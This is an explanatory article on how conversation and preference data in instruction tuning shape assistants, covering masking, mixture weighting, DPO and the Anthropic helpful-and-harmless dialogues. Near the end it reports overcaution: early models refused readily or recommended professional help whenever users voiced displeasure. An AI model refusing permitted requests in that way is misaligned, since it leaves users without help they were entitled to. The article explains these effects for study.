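# How adding dialogue data to instruction tuning affects helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness

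## What instruction tuning is and what counts as dialogue data

Instruction tuning trains a language model to answer requests instead of just continuing text. Developers start with a base model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). They then train it further on requests paired with good answers. Many developers also add conversations, or records of which of two answers a judge preferred, hoping to make the assistant more useful and better behaved. Research on whether this works has produced conflicting results, partly because "dialogue data" covers several different things.

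A base model needs instruction tuning because it treats a question as text to extend. Given a request for a soup recipe, it might produce the recipe or three more requests, since either could plausibly come next on a web forum. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a mismatch between predicting the next token and following an instruction.

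Early instruction tuning drew on academic datasets. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters. Researchers grouped existing language tasks into clusters by type, trained the model on all the clusters but one, and tested it on the remaining one. FLAN did substantially better than its base model on types of task that its instruction tuning had not included. Much of this task-style data has very short answers. In one example reproduced in *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the premise is that a terrorist set off a bomb. The model must choose whether the more plausible effect is (1) that the bomb exploded or (2) that someone deactivated it, and the complete correct answer is "1".

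In a conversation, the meaning of a message can depend on earlier messages. Suppose a user asks whether the moon or the sun is bigger, and the assistant answers that the sun is. If the user then asks "By how much?", the assistant needs the first exchange to understand the question and reply that the sun is about 400 times as wide. Training on single questions gives a model no practice at using earlier messages to interpret later ones.

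Developers usually train on a mixture of several kinds of data, in which each dataset has a certain share. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists about 2.15 million prompts for the instruction tuning of its Instruct version. About 14 percent come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, 4 percent from FLAN, and a third of one percent from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. Most of the rest is mathematics, code, logic puzzles, tool use and safety data. Even a small dataset can matter. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that early versions of Mellum 2, a model for programming work, consistently introduced themselves as Google's assistant, although no Google model had generated any of the training data. The developers added a small set of dialogues in which the assistant gives its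 correct name, and repeated it three times in the mixture.

### How a conversation becomes a training sequence

A chat model, like a base model, only continues a sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that develops a widely used library for running open models, calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models. A developer therefore has to convert each conversation into a single string, with markers to show who is speaking.

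Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, used a typical format, with one special marker before every user message, another before every assistant reply, and an end marker after each reply. The conversation about the sun becomes user marker, first question, assistant marker, first answer, end marker, and then the same pattern for the follow-up. When someone later uses the model, the software formats the conversation so far and adds an assistant marker, and the model generates text until it produces the end marker. Without that last assistant marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

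Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but format dialogue with different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. Anyone comparing two training mixtures has to check for this, since testing a model with the wrong template can make good data look as if it hurt performance.

### Which tokens the model learns from

The usual method of instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers token by token. Write the sequence as tokens t_1, t_2 and so on, and let p(t_j | t_<j) be the probability that the model assigns to token j given all the tokens before it. Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

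L = −Σ log p(t_j | t_<j), summed over assistant tokens only.

A token that the model assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum, while one assigned 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training therefore adjusts the model most where it gave the correct token a low probability.

Leaving the other tokens out of the sum is called masking. The model still uses the user's words as context for predicting each reply, but it isn't trained to predict those words. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes one way to set the mask, in which the software formats everything before the assistant's turn, counts the tokens, and labels each one −100, which the loss calculation ignores. The end marker usually stays in the sum. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a related setting in which researchers included the turn-ending token so that the model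 would learn to finish its turns.

In a long conversation, the developer must also decide which replies to train the model on. For the version of Mellum 2 that answers directly, the team computed the loss on every assistant turn. For the version that reasons before answering, they computed it only on the last turn. To compensate for the replies this left out, they turned each conversation into as many as five training examples, each ending at a different reply.

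Training on the whole dialogue means summing the loss over every token, so the model also learns to write the user's lines. In one project, Iyer and colleagues computed the loss only on the answers for task-style items, but on the entire transcript for chat data. Only a line break separated the speakers in these transcripts. A model trained this way learns how conversations tend to go, but isn't trained specifically to play the assistant.

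Reversing the mask shows how much it affects what a model learns. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) used 343,951 WildChat conversations, the sort of material that normally trains assistants, to train base models to produce the user's turns and so simulate a user. It measured how well the models fit real users' messages by perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts a text, where lower is better. On held-out WildChat messages, without any hint of what the user wanted, the 8-billion-parameter user model scored 5.6, while an ordinary assistant of the same size and family scored 26.2.

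Masking is nearly universal, but there is less evidence that it makes a better assistant than its popularity suggests. Chatterjee and colleagues gave prompt tokens and answer tokens separate weights between 0 and 1 and trained 525 models, covering 35 weightings for each of 15 pairings of model and dataset. The standard setting, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the answer, never had the best average score over five benchmarks. Full weight on both was best in one of the 15 pairings. The best weighting beat the standard one by 6.55 percent on average, but this overstates the advantage, because the best weighting was picked from many by its benchmark score, while the standard one was fixed. In several pairings the gain was below 2 percent.

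*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that including the prompt in the loss helped most when instructions were long and answers brief, or when there were few training examples, and attributed the gain to less overfitting. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026) reports a small comparison on dialogue, in which models were trained to converse in character and a judge model guessed from three biographies who was speaking. With all the context visible, the judge was right 84.0 percent of the time when the loss covered the whole sequence and 83.1 percent when it covered only the final turn. A difference that small, from one training seed, is no reason to prefer either. Masking is better understood as a way to choose which role the model learns than as a dependable way to raise scores.

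### The kinds of dialogue data

The term "dialogue data" covers five kinds of material, which differ mainly in who wrote the text the model learns to produce.

- **Chat between people** has no assistant in it; in the sample that Iyer and colleagues print, two strangers talk about cats, their ages and a former career as a tailor.
- **Assistant conversations written by volunteers** have people playing both parts, as in OpenAssistant, whose contributors worked from detailed guidelines and also supplied some 460,000 quality ratings, according to NLP News' *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data*.
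- **Logs of real users with a chatbot** join human requests to machine replies, and include WildChat and ShareGPT, the latter a collection of conversations that users chose to share.
- **Conversations generated by a model** have no human speaker at all; for the Baize dataset, ChatGPT played both user and assistant, starting from questions posted on Quora and Stack Overflow.
- **Preference pairs** attach two answers to the same request and mark one as better, which lets methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train on the contrast between them.

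Preference pairs do not have to reflect a person's preference. *Olmo 3* built many of its pairs by taking the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. In multi-turn conversations, the two versions differed only in the last turn, so that it was clear which reply the preference label applied to.

A dataset's name also doesn't reliably indicate its contents. When the same team assembled its SFT mixture, it replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Two studies can therefore both report training on the same well-known set of user logs, and share the users' messages, but teach their models quite different replies.

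These sources differ from task-style data in length as much as in authorship. In the version of FLAN that Wang and colleagues used, the average prompt was eleven times as long as the answer, while in ShareGPT the average reply was five times as long as the prompt and a conversation had about three rounds. If prompts are masked, about 8 percent of the FLAN text and 83 percent of the ShareGPT text count towards the loss. A developer who mixes equal numbers of examples from the two and sums the loss over tokens therefore gives the conversations far more than half of the training signal. Shi and colleagues found that learning from the prompt helped with data like FLAN, which has long prompts and short answers.

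### Helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness

Researchers usually judge an assistant by aims that go back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic in which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called for assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words for being simple and memorable, and conceded that all three are at least somewhat subjective.

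A *helpful* assistant, on their account, clearly tries to do the task or answer the question as concisely as it can, and asks for any details it needs. Experiments usually measure this by having a person or another model pick the more helpful of two answers. A *harmless* assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. What counts as harm varies with culture and context, so any measured rate of harmful answers depends on someone's choice of what an assistant should refuse.

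*Truthfulness* is narrower than the honesty in the original trio because it covers only whether a model's statements are correct. For Askell and colleagues, honesty also includes calibration, so that an assistant claiming 80 percent confidence is right 80 percent of the time, and candour about the assistant's own abilities. A model could do well on a test of facts and still imply that it can book a flight when it cannot. In practice, researchers have treated the two as one because factual accuracy is easier to score. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the sequel to the 2021 paper, evaluated honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods.

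These aims can conflict. If a user asks for help building a bomb to use against other people, the most helpful answer for that user harms everyone else. Askell and colleagues thought conflicts like this were harder to resolve than those that concern only one person. When an honest answer hurts the feelings of the person who asked, one can still argue that the truth serves that person's interests overall, so the conflict is only apparent. That argument doesn't apply to the bomb-maker and the victims, so the developer has to decide whose interests come first. The training data reflects that decision even if nobody made it deliberately. For example, a model trained on conversations in which the assistant always complies learns to comply.

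### Two results that seem to disagree

Early experiments with dialogue data gave conflicting results. In 2022, Iyer and colleagues found that a training mixture with just half a percent of dialogue lowered their model's average score on tasks posed without worked examples. A year later, Wang and colleagues trained one base model separately on each of twelve datasets, and GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the highest rating to the version trained on ShareGPT's user conversations. Iyer's team trained on entire chat transcripts and scored mostly short answers to set tasks, while Wang's team masked the users' words during training and had GPT-4 judge open-ended replies. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, and neither experiment isolated their effects.

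## Choosing the conversations and their share of the mixture

Iyer and colleagues used chat between people as their dialogue data, while the best-rated dataset in Wang and colleagues' comparison came from people using ChatGPT. A model learns different habits from these two kinds of conversation, such as how much to write and when to refuse. A developer therefore has to choose the source before deciding how much dialogue to add.

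### Where the conversations come from

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset to which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed. Each conversation is a tree that starts with one volunteer's request and branches as others write competing replies and respond to them. Volunteers also rank the competing replies, so the dataset can double as preference data. They were asked to write polite, concise answers, warn about dangerous activities, and refuse illegal or highly inappropriate requests, but the guidelines did not rule out large categories of request altogether. The volunteers were a fairly narrow group. In a survey of contributors, 89 percent identified as male and the median age was 26. A small number of people wrote a large part of the text.

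*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a free public website where people could chat with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after agreeing to have their transcripts collected and shared. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 62 percent of the opening requests were for help with writing and about 7 percent were for code.

ShareGPT's users, by contrast, presumably posted the conversations they liked. They had not agreed to their use as training data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, therefore left out ShareGPT and used WildChat instead. The same objection seems to apply to *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a newer collection of 142,808 conversations gathered by searching the Internet Archive for links that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public.

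Machine-generated dialogue raises no questions about users' consent, and a developer can produce as much of it as needed on chosen topics. UltraChat is a large collection of this kind, similar to Baize. Some of its prompts are also in the preference dataset UltraFeedback, through which they reach other mixtures. SmolTalk, a more recent mixture built to train small chat models, contains about 1.1 million largely machine-written examples. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) found in *Fixing It in Post* that 70 percent of it was multi-turn.

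The table compares the sources for which similar counts exist. The last column gives the percentage of user turns, then of assistant turns, that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as toxic. A dash means none of these comparisons gives a figure.

| Dataset | Who wrote the requests | Who wrote the replies | Mean turns | Mean tokens per reply | Toxic turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Volunteers | Volunteers | 2.3 | 212 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
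| ShareGPT (2023) | Chatbot users | Various models | 3.5 | 348 | 0.2 / 0.3 |
| Baize (2023) | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 3.1 | 53 | – |
| WildChat (2024) | Chatbot users | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 2.5 | 441 | 6.1 / 5.2 |
| WildChat, later release | Chatbot users | Several OpenAI models | 1.6 | 520 | – |
| ShareChat (2025) | Chatbot users | Five companies' chatbots | 4.6 | 1,115 | 2.9 / 3.2 |

Most sessions are shorter than the means suggest. Only 41 percent of conversations in the first WildChat release go beyond one turn, and the median in ShareChat is two turns. Figures for the same dataset also vary with what researchers count. Zhao and colleagues list 46,283 OpenAssistant conversations averaging 2.3 turns, while Wang and colleagues trained on 34,795 averaging 1.6. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) reduces the same collection's 161,443 messages to 22,079 usable English prompts.

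Refusals are harder to count than toxic text. Logs contain them because the chatbots sometimes refused, but how often varies by month. The share of toxic replies in WildChat fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a model update that OpenAI released on June 27. A developer who samples from that spring gets replies from a more compliant assistant than one who samples from the autumn. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that the largest public release runs to July 2025 and includes replies from GPT-4o and o1. That release leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, which makes it safer to train on but probably also removes many good refusals, since a refusal usually follows the kind of request that a filter flags.

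### Filtering replies and rewriting them

Automatic toxicity filters often flag different turns. Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers on WildChat. At least one flagged 10.5 percent of user turns, but both flagged only 3.7 percent. The researchers read turns that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic. Filtering with only OpenAI's tool, one of the two, would have missed about four in ten of the turns that at least one classifier flagged.

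People remove messages for problems that toxicity classifiers don't measure. The messages OpenAssistant's moderators deleted were more toxic on average than those they kept, but still had low toxicity scores. The average obscenity score, for example, was 2.0 percent for deleted messages and 0.6 percent for the rest. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that moderators also deleted messages for factual errors or poor grammar. Filtering only for toxicity would leave those messages in the mixture.

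For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues chose replies mainly by who wrote them. They generally kept answers by people or by leading models such as GPT-4o, and from WildChat they took only the conversations with GPT-4. They dropped empty replies and replies that mentioned a model or its developer. If a prompt had no answer, or only one from a weaker model, they used GPT-4o to write a new one. They also checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data by looking for runs of eight tokens that appeared in both, and removed about 5 percent of the WildChat subset because it overlapped with their safety tests.

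Some experimental evidence supports filtering by quality. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on 2,000 filtered answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the other on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT rated the first model's responses about half a point higher for helpfulness on a six-point scale. The filter removed answers that were very short, very long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers, so some of the gain probably came from a style that suits an assistant.

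Having a stronger model rewrite the replies keeps the variety of real requests and replaces mediocre answers with better, more uniform ones. The new answers also carry over the stronger model's mistakes and refusal patterns, and they may be much longer. Alpaca pairs 52,002 machine-written requests with answers from an older OpenAI model that average 65 tokens. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 162 tokens in a version with answers from GPT-4, which provides two and a half times as many answer tokens to learn from in the same number of examples.

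### Why a share counted in examples misleads

A developer who reports that 5 percent of a mixture is dialogue is usually counting examples, which understates the weight of long replies in a loss summed over tokens. Suppose that a fraction p of the replies comes from a dialogue dataset with an average length of a tokens, and the rest from a task dataset with an average of b. The dialogue then supplies this share of the trained tokens:

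pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Wang and colleagues give average reply lengths of 357.8 tokens for ShareGPT and 31.2 for their version of FLAN. If ShareGPT supplies 5 of every 100 replies and FLAN supplies the rest, ShareGPT contributes about 1,789 tokens and FLAN about 2,964. Dialogue then makes up about 38 percent of the trained tokens, although it supplies only 5 percent of the replies.

The dialogue's share of the tokens depends heavily on the dataset and on whether the developer counts replies or conversations. If 5 percent of the replies came from Baize, they would supply 8 percent of the tokens, while the same share from OpenAssistant would supply 26 percent. An average ShareGPT conversation contains 3.2 replies, so if 5 percent of the examples are ShareGPT conversations, they supply about 66 percent of the tokens. To hold ShareGPT to 5 percent of the tokens, the developer would have to limit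 it to roughly one in every 220 replies in the mixture.

This share still doesn't measure how much the model learns from the conversations, because a long but predictable reply adds less to the loss than its length suggests.

### Averaging over tokens or over examples

All of this assumes that every token has equal weight, which depends on how the training software averages the loss. Take two examples with n₁ and n₂ trained tokens, whose token losses add up to l₁ and l₂. Averaging over tokens gives

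(l₁ + l₂) / (n₁ + n₂),

while averaging within each example first gives

(l₁/n₁ + l₂/n₂) / 2.

The second formula gives both examples the same weight whatever their length. In the mixture above, with each reply as a separate example, ShareGPT's weight drops from 38 percent back to 5 percent, and a token in an average FLAN answer counts about eleven times as much as a token in an average ShareGPT reply. If each example is a whole conversation, ShareGPT's weight drops from 66 percent to 5 percent.

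Developers can switch between the two without meaning to. A batch of examples often doesn't fit in a processor's memory, so the software handles a few at a time and combines the results, a technique called gradient accumulation. If it averages the loss within each small group before combining them, an example's weight depends on how many examples fit in memory at once, so two teams could train on identical data and still give dialogue quite different weights. Lambert and colleagues discovered this when models trained with their own software did worse than models trained in other set-ups. They traced most of the gap to how a widely used library averaged the loss.

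Their solution was to add up the token losses without dividing, which weights all tokens equally but requires a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model). They found that equal token weights generally gave better results on their early mixtures. Equal weighting is a sensible default, partly because it no longer depends on the hardware. Averaging by example suits a developer who needs exact short answers and doesn't want essays to outweigh them, but it gives an answer of just "1" as much weight as a page of advice.

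### What task data and code do to an assistant

In *Understanding the Instruction Mixture for Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that compared twelve datasets, tested how the kinds of data in a mixture affect each other. They took 20,000 examples from each of three datasets: P3, which contains academic language tasks reworded as requests; CodeAlpaca, which contains programming requests; and Alpaca, which contains general requests. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open base model from Meta, on all seven possible combinations of these datasets. The base model without this training was an eighth condition.

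In the table, "tasks" is the average score over six multiple-choice and similar benchmarks, and "code" is the percentage of programming problems solved at the first attempt. "Chat" is the average score out of 100 that GPT-4 gave to replies to 1,180 requests, which it graded on eight qualities, such as factuality, completeness and readability.

| Training data | Tasks, 7B | Code, 7B | Chat, 7B | Tasks, 13B | Code, 13B | Chat, 13B |
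|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 13.7 | – | 58.8 | 15.4 | – |
| Alpaca | 56.9 | 13.5 | 60.6 | 61.0 | 15.1 | 64.0 |
| CodeAlpaca | 56.2 | 16.2 | 57.4 | 60.7 | 17.9 | 62.4 |
| P3 | 58.2 | 4.6 | 45.8 | 61.1 | 0.3 | 47.8 |
| Alpaca + CodeAlpaca | 56.1 | 17.5 | 61.2 | 59.5 | 17.1 | 65.6 |
| Alpaca + P3 | 56.9 | 13.8 | 58.2 | 61.0 | 8.3 | 61.0 |
| CodeAlpaca + P3 | 57.9 | 16.8 | 54.2 | 61.9 | 18.2 | 58.2 |
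| All three | 57.1 | 16.0 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 20.2 | 61.4 |

Adding P3 to Alpaca lowered the chat score from 60.6 to 58.2 in the smaller model and from 64.0 to 61.0 in the larger one. (The paper's text puts these drops at 2.8 and 3.6 points, but its scores differ by 2.4 and 3.0.) The chat score also fell in both models when P3 was added to CodeAlpaca, or to Alpaca and CodeAlpaca together. The drops varied from 1.6 to 4.2 points, but all six comparisons showed one, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

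The answers suffered mainly in completeness and insightfulness. The 7B model trained only on P3 nearly matched the one trained on Alpaca for logical correctness, with 47.2 against 47.6, but it scored 29.0 against 48.0 for completeness and 30.4 against 50.4 for insightfulness. One would expect this pattern from a model that has learned to give brief answers to set tasks.

The effect in the other direction was much larger. Adding Alpaca to P3 raised the chat score by 12.4 points in the 7B model and 13.2 in the 13B model, and lowered the score on the task benchmarks by 1.2 and 0.2 points. Adding general requests therefore looks worthwhile for a developer who already has a lot of task data. Adding code to Alpaca raised the chat score by only 0.6 and 1.6 points, which is weak evidence that code improves chat.

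The combined mixtures were also bigger, since each dataset added 20,000 examples. Size probably doesn't explain the results, because benchmark scores levelled off at about 10,000 examples per dataset.

The researchers also varied the ratio, but only for the 7B model. They kept 20,000 Alpaca examples and changed the amounts of P3 and CodeAlpaca relative to them, from none to twice as many. Scores on the task and code benchmarks first fell, then rose to a peak at a ratio of 1.5, and dipped slightly at 2. These results don't establish 1.5 as the right ratio for an assistant, because the task average varied by only about half a point across the range and the sweep didn't include chat scores.

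Although the paper calls Alpaca's category "general chatting", every Alpaca example is a single request with a single answer. The experiment therefore shows how academic tasks affect the quality of one-off replies, but it didn't test whether conversation data helps.

### Thirty dialogues

Zhou and colleagues tested whether LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model, could hold a conversation after they had trained it on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers, none of them multi-turn. They held ten live conversations with it and graded each reply as a failure, a pass or excellent. The model often referred back correctly to earlier messages, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow a request within the first three exchanges.

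The researchers then collected 30 dialogues, writing ten themselves and adapting the other 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads. They trained the base model again on all 1,030 examples and held ten more conversations from the same prompts. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The new version was better in seven conversations and tied in three.

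Ten conversations is a tiny test, and replies within a conversation aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil the next several turns. Still, if the two versions had been equally good, all seven results would favor the same version only about once in 64 tries. Zhou and colleagues say the result supports their view that a model learns nearly all its abilities from its original training text, and that instruction tuning mainly teaches it which format to use. On that view, a few dialogues are enough to get a strong base model to take earlier messages into account.

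Models trained on far more conversations than LIMA can still do worse on follow-up questions than on first questions. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on unfiltered WildChat logs and tested it on MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. It scored 6.8 on the first turn and 5.9 on the second. Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on ShareGPT with the same settings, scored 6.7 and 5.6. GPT-4 itself scored 9.0 on both turns, so the follow-up questions weren't simply too hard. The WildChat model and Vicuna were much smaller than LIMA, which may partly explain their lower second-turn scores.

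The advice to prefer a few good examples also has limits. In LIMA's tests on Stack Exchange data, using up to sixteen times as many examples did not improve the helpfulness ratings ChatGPT gave the model's responses. In Lambert and colleagues' work on Tülu 3, however, the average score on a broad set of benchmarks kept rising up to the full mixture of 939,344 prompts, with large gains in mathematics, although truthfulness scores fell. The two findings are compatible if a model needs few examples to learn an assistant's manner but many to improve at particular skills. In that case, a modest number of well-made dialogues could form part of a much larger mixture.

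### Selecting whole conversations

Most methods for selecting training data score one request and one answer at a time, so they can miss a conversation that drifts off topic or repeats itself even though each reply looks fine. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (Li, Zhang and Ye, 2026) proposes MDS, which scores complete dialogues in two stages.

The first stage selects for variety. Software turns each user message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages these lists over each dialogue, and sorts the dialogues into 1,000 groups with similar averages. Within each group, it repeatedly picks the dialogue that is most typical of the group and least like those already picked, until it has kept half. Because an average ignores order, this stage treats a sensible sequence of questions the same as those questions shuffled.

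The second stage scores the answers. A language model lists the entities (people, places and other named things) in each answer, and the score is the fraction of them that the user has mentioned plus the fraction that earlier answers have not. For example, if a user asks about trains from Paris to Rome and the first answer names Paris, Rome, Milan and Turin, two of the four come from the user and all four are new, so the score is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If the next answer names the same four cities, it scores 0.5. The model also rates whether each answer has the right form, such as steps for a how-to question, and MDS discards dialogues that do badly on this. Neither score measures whether an answer is true.

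Li and colleagues used MDS to choose 10,000 Baize dialogues, then trained two instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter models on them. Across twelve measures from three multi-turn tests, MDS had the best average rank for both models, ahead of random selection, the full dataset and methods designed for single turns. The differences were often small. On one test, a GPT-4o judge gave the Llama model 8.16 out of 10 with MDS, 8.00 with random dialogues and 8.09 with all of Baize.

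On another test, TopDial, the Qwen model scored 7.71 before this training, 7.32 after training on the MDS selection and 7.15 after training on random dialogues. The MDS selection therefore reduced the loss but did not prevent it. Researchers comparing selection methods can miss such a loss unless they also test the model without the added data.

### Choosing the shares

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues set the shares largely by trial. They first trained a separate model for each skill to see how good it could get when trained for that skill alone. They then combined the data and kept adding, removing and shrinking datasets to bring the general model closer to those levels. The final mixture had 100,000 prompts from WildChat, almost 11 percent of the total, which they kept because real requests improved general chat. OpenAssistant supplied only 7,132 prompts. With this approach, the team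 knew what each dataset was for, but it takes many training runs. The choices can also fit the benchmarks that guided them too closely, so the team set aside a second group of tests.

Djuhera and colleagues tried to choose training data more systematically. They combined the Tülu 3 mixture, which is 95 percent single-turn, with SmolTalk, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label every example by task type, request quality and response quality, reading multi-turn conversations in full. Poor requests tended to have poor answers in single-turn data, but multi-turn conversations often had good answers even after an unclear start, because the user clarified the request later. Filtering conversations by their opening message would remove some of these.

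Selecting only for quality gave disappointing results. The researchers sampled about 100,000 examples from each mixture and kept the roughly 80,000 in total with the best-rated requests and responses. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on this selection averaged 48.3 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 48.1 for a model trained on the Tülu sample and 48.9 for one trained on the SmolTalk sample. It did worse than both models at writing code and following precise instructions. The filter had changed the balance of tasks, reducing requests for information to 12 percent, from 25 percent in Tülu and 20 percent in SmolTalk.

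They then slightly lowered the quality thresholds for task types that had become scarce, which restored about 3,000 examples. The Llama model's score rose from 66.6 to 69.5 on school mathematics and from 48.8 to 51.2 on coding, but its instruction-following score fell slightly. Applying the same recipe to the complete datasets produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples. A Llama model trained on TuluTalk averaged 51.6, compared with 51.4 for SmolTalk and 50.3 for Tülu.

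TuluTalk leads SmolTalk by 0.24 points. When Lambert and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter model five times, changing only the random seed, its average over a different set of benchmarks varied by 0.3. TuluTalk's lead is therefore too small to count as a real improvement in quality. Its smaller size is a more convincing advantage, since it matches SmolTalk with 27 percent fewer examples. Building it requires paying for a large model to read and label both datasets, so the saving makes most sense for a team that will train on TuluTalk many times.

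SmolTalk scored slightly above Tülu overall, which suggests that a mixture can be mostly multi-turn without scoring worse overall, although it was about four points behind on one coding test. The two mixtures also differ in topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so SmolTalk's higher score can't be attributed to the number of turns. None of the 14 benchmarks involves a conversation, so this way of choosing shares could discard useful dialogue without lowering any score.

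## Adding preference data as demonstrations or as ranked pairs

The datasets described so far give the model one answer to reproduce for each request. Preference data also includes a rejected answer. Some developers discard the rejected answers and add the preferred ones to the SFT mixture as ordinary demonstrations. Others finish SFT first and then train on the pairs, usually with DPO, so that the model also learns from the rejected answers.

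### What the rejected answer adds

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method, developers train a separate reward model to score answers, then train the assistant to write answers that score well, typically with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). DPO needs no reward model. It computes a loss directly from each pair:

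L = −log σ(β · (log [p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − log [p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)]))

Here x is the conversation so far, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. The model being trained assigns probability p to a whole answer, and a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, assigns it probability p_ref. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Larger values of the constant β keep the model closer to the reference.

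The formula assumes a standard model of human choice, in which a judge prefers y_w with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the two answers. For the model that maximizes reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the reference, an answer's reward equals β log(p/p_ref) plus a term that depends only on x. That term cancels in r_w − r_l, so the model's own probabilities can replace a reward model.

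For the earlier question about how much bigger the sun is than the moon, the preferred answer is that the sun is about 400 times as wide, and the rejected answer is that it is about twice as wide. The table gives four possible states of the model, with β set to 0.1. The SFT loss is the loss on the preferred answer alone.

| State of the model | p(preferred) | p(rejected) | SFT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
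| Before training (same as reference) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 3.91 | 0.693 |
| Preferred answer rises | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.51 | 0.673 |
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.51 | 0.608 |
| Both fall | 0.01 | 0.002 | 4.61 | 0.585 |

The SFT loss is the same in the second and third states, even though the model in the second state still gives the wrong answer more often than the right one. Most of the drop in DPO loss from the first state to the third comes from making the wrong answer less likely. If both answers start with the same words, the terms for those words cancel, so DPO trains only on the text from the point where the answers first differ.

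The last row has the lowest DPO loss of the four, yet the correct answer is half as probable as it was at the start. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so a developer can't tell from a falling DPO loss that good answers have become more likely.

DPO also makes larger adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The researchers found that without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

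### Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues

Much of the early work on both methods used the dialogues that Anthropic collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two replies, chose one, and continued the conversation from it. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply, so the other reply is the preferred one for training. The researchers collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

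The researchers let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, and the labels are noisy. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

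The helpfulness and harmlessness halves of the data also conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one half did much worse than chance on the other. Replying "I can't answer that" is safe when someone asks for help with a robbery but useless when someone asks for a recipe. Refusal is also easier to learn than helpfulness. Some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

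The way the researchers collected the harmlessness data made this worse. Each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so the data rarely showed a good assistant handling a persistent user, for example by explaining the problem and trying to dissuade them. The researchers partly corrected the imbalance by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advised others to have crowdworkers choose the better reply instead.

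In the harmless half, only the final reply in each conversation is the less harmful of two. Crowdworkers chose the earlier assistant replies for being harmful, so a developer who uses this half for SFT and computes the loss on every assistant turn trains the model to reproduce harmful replies.

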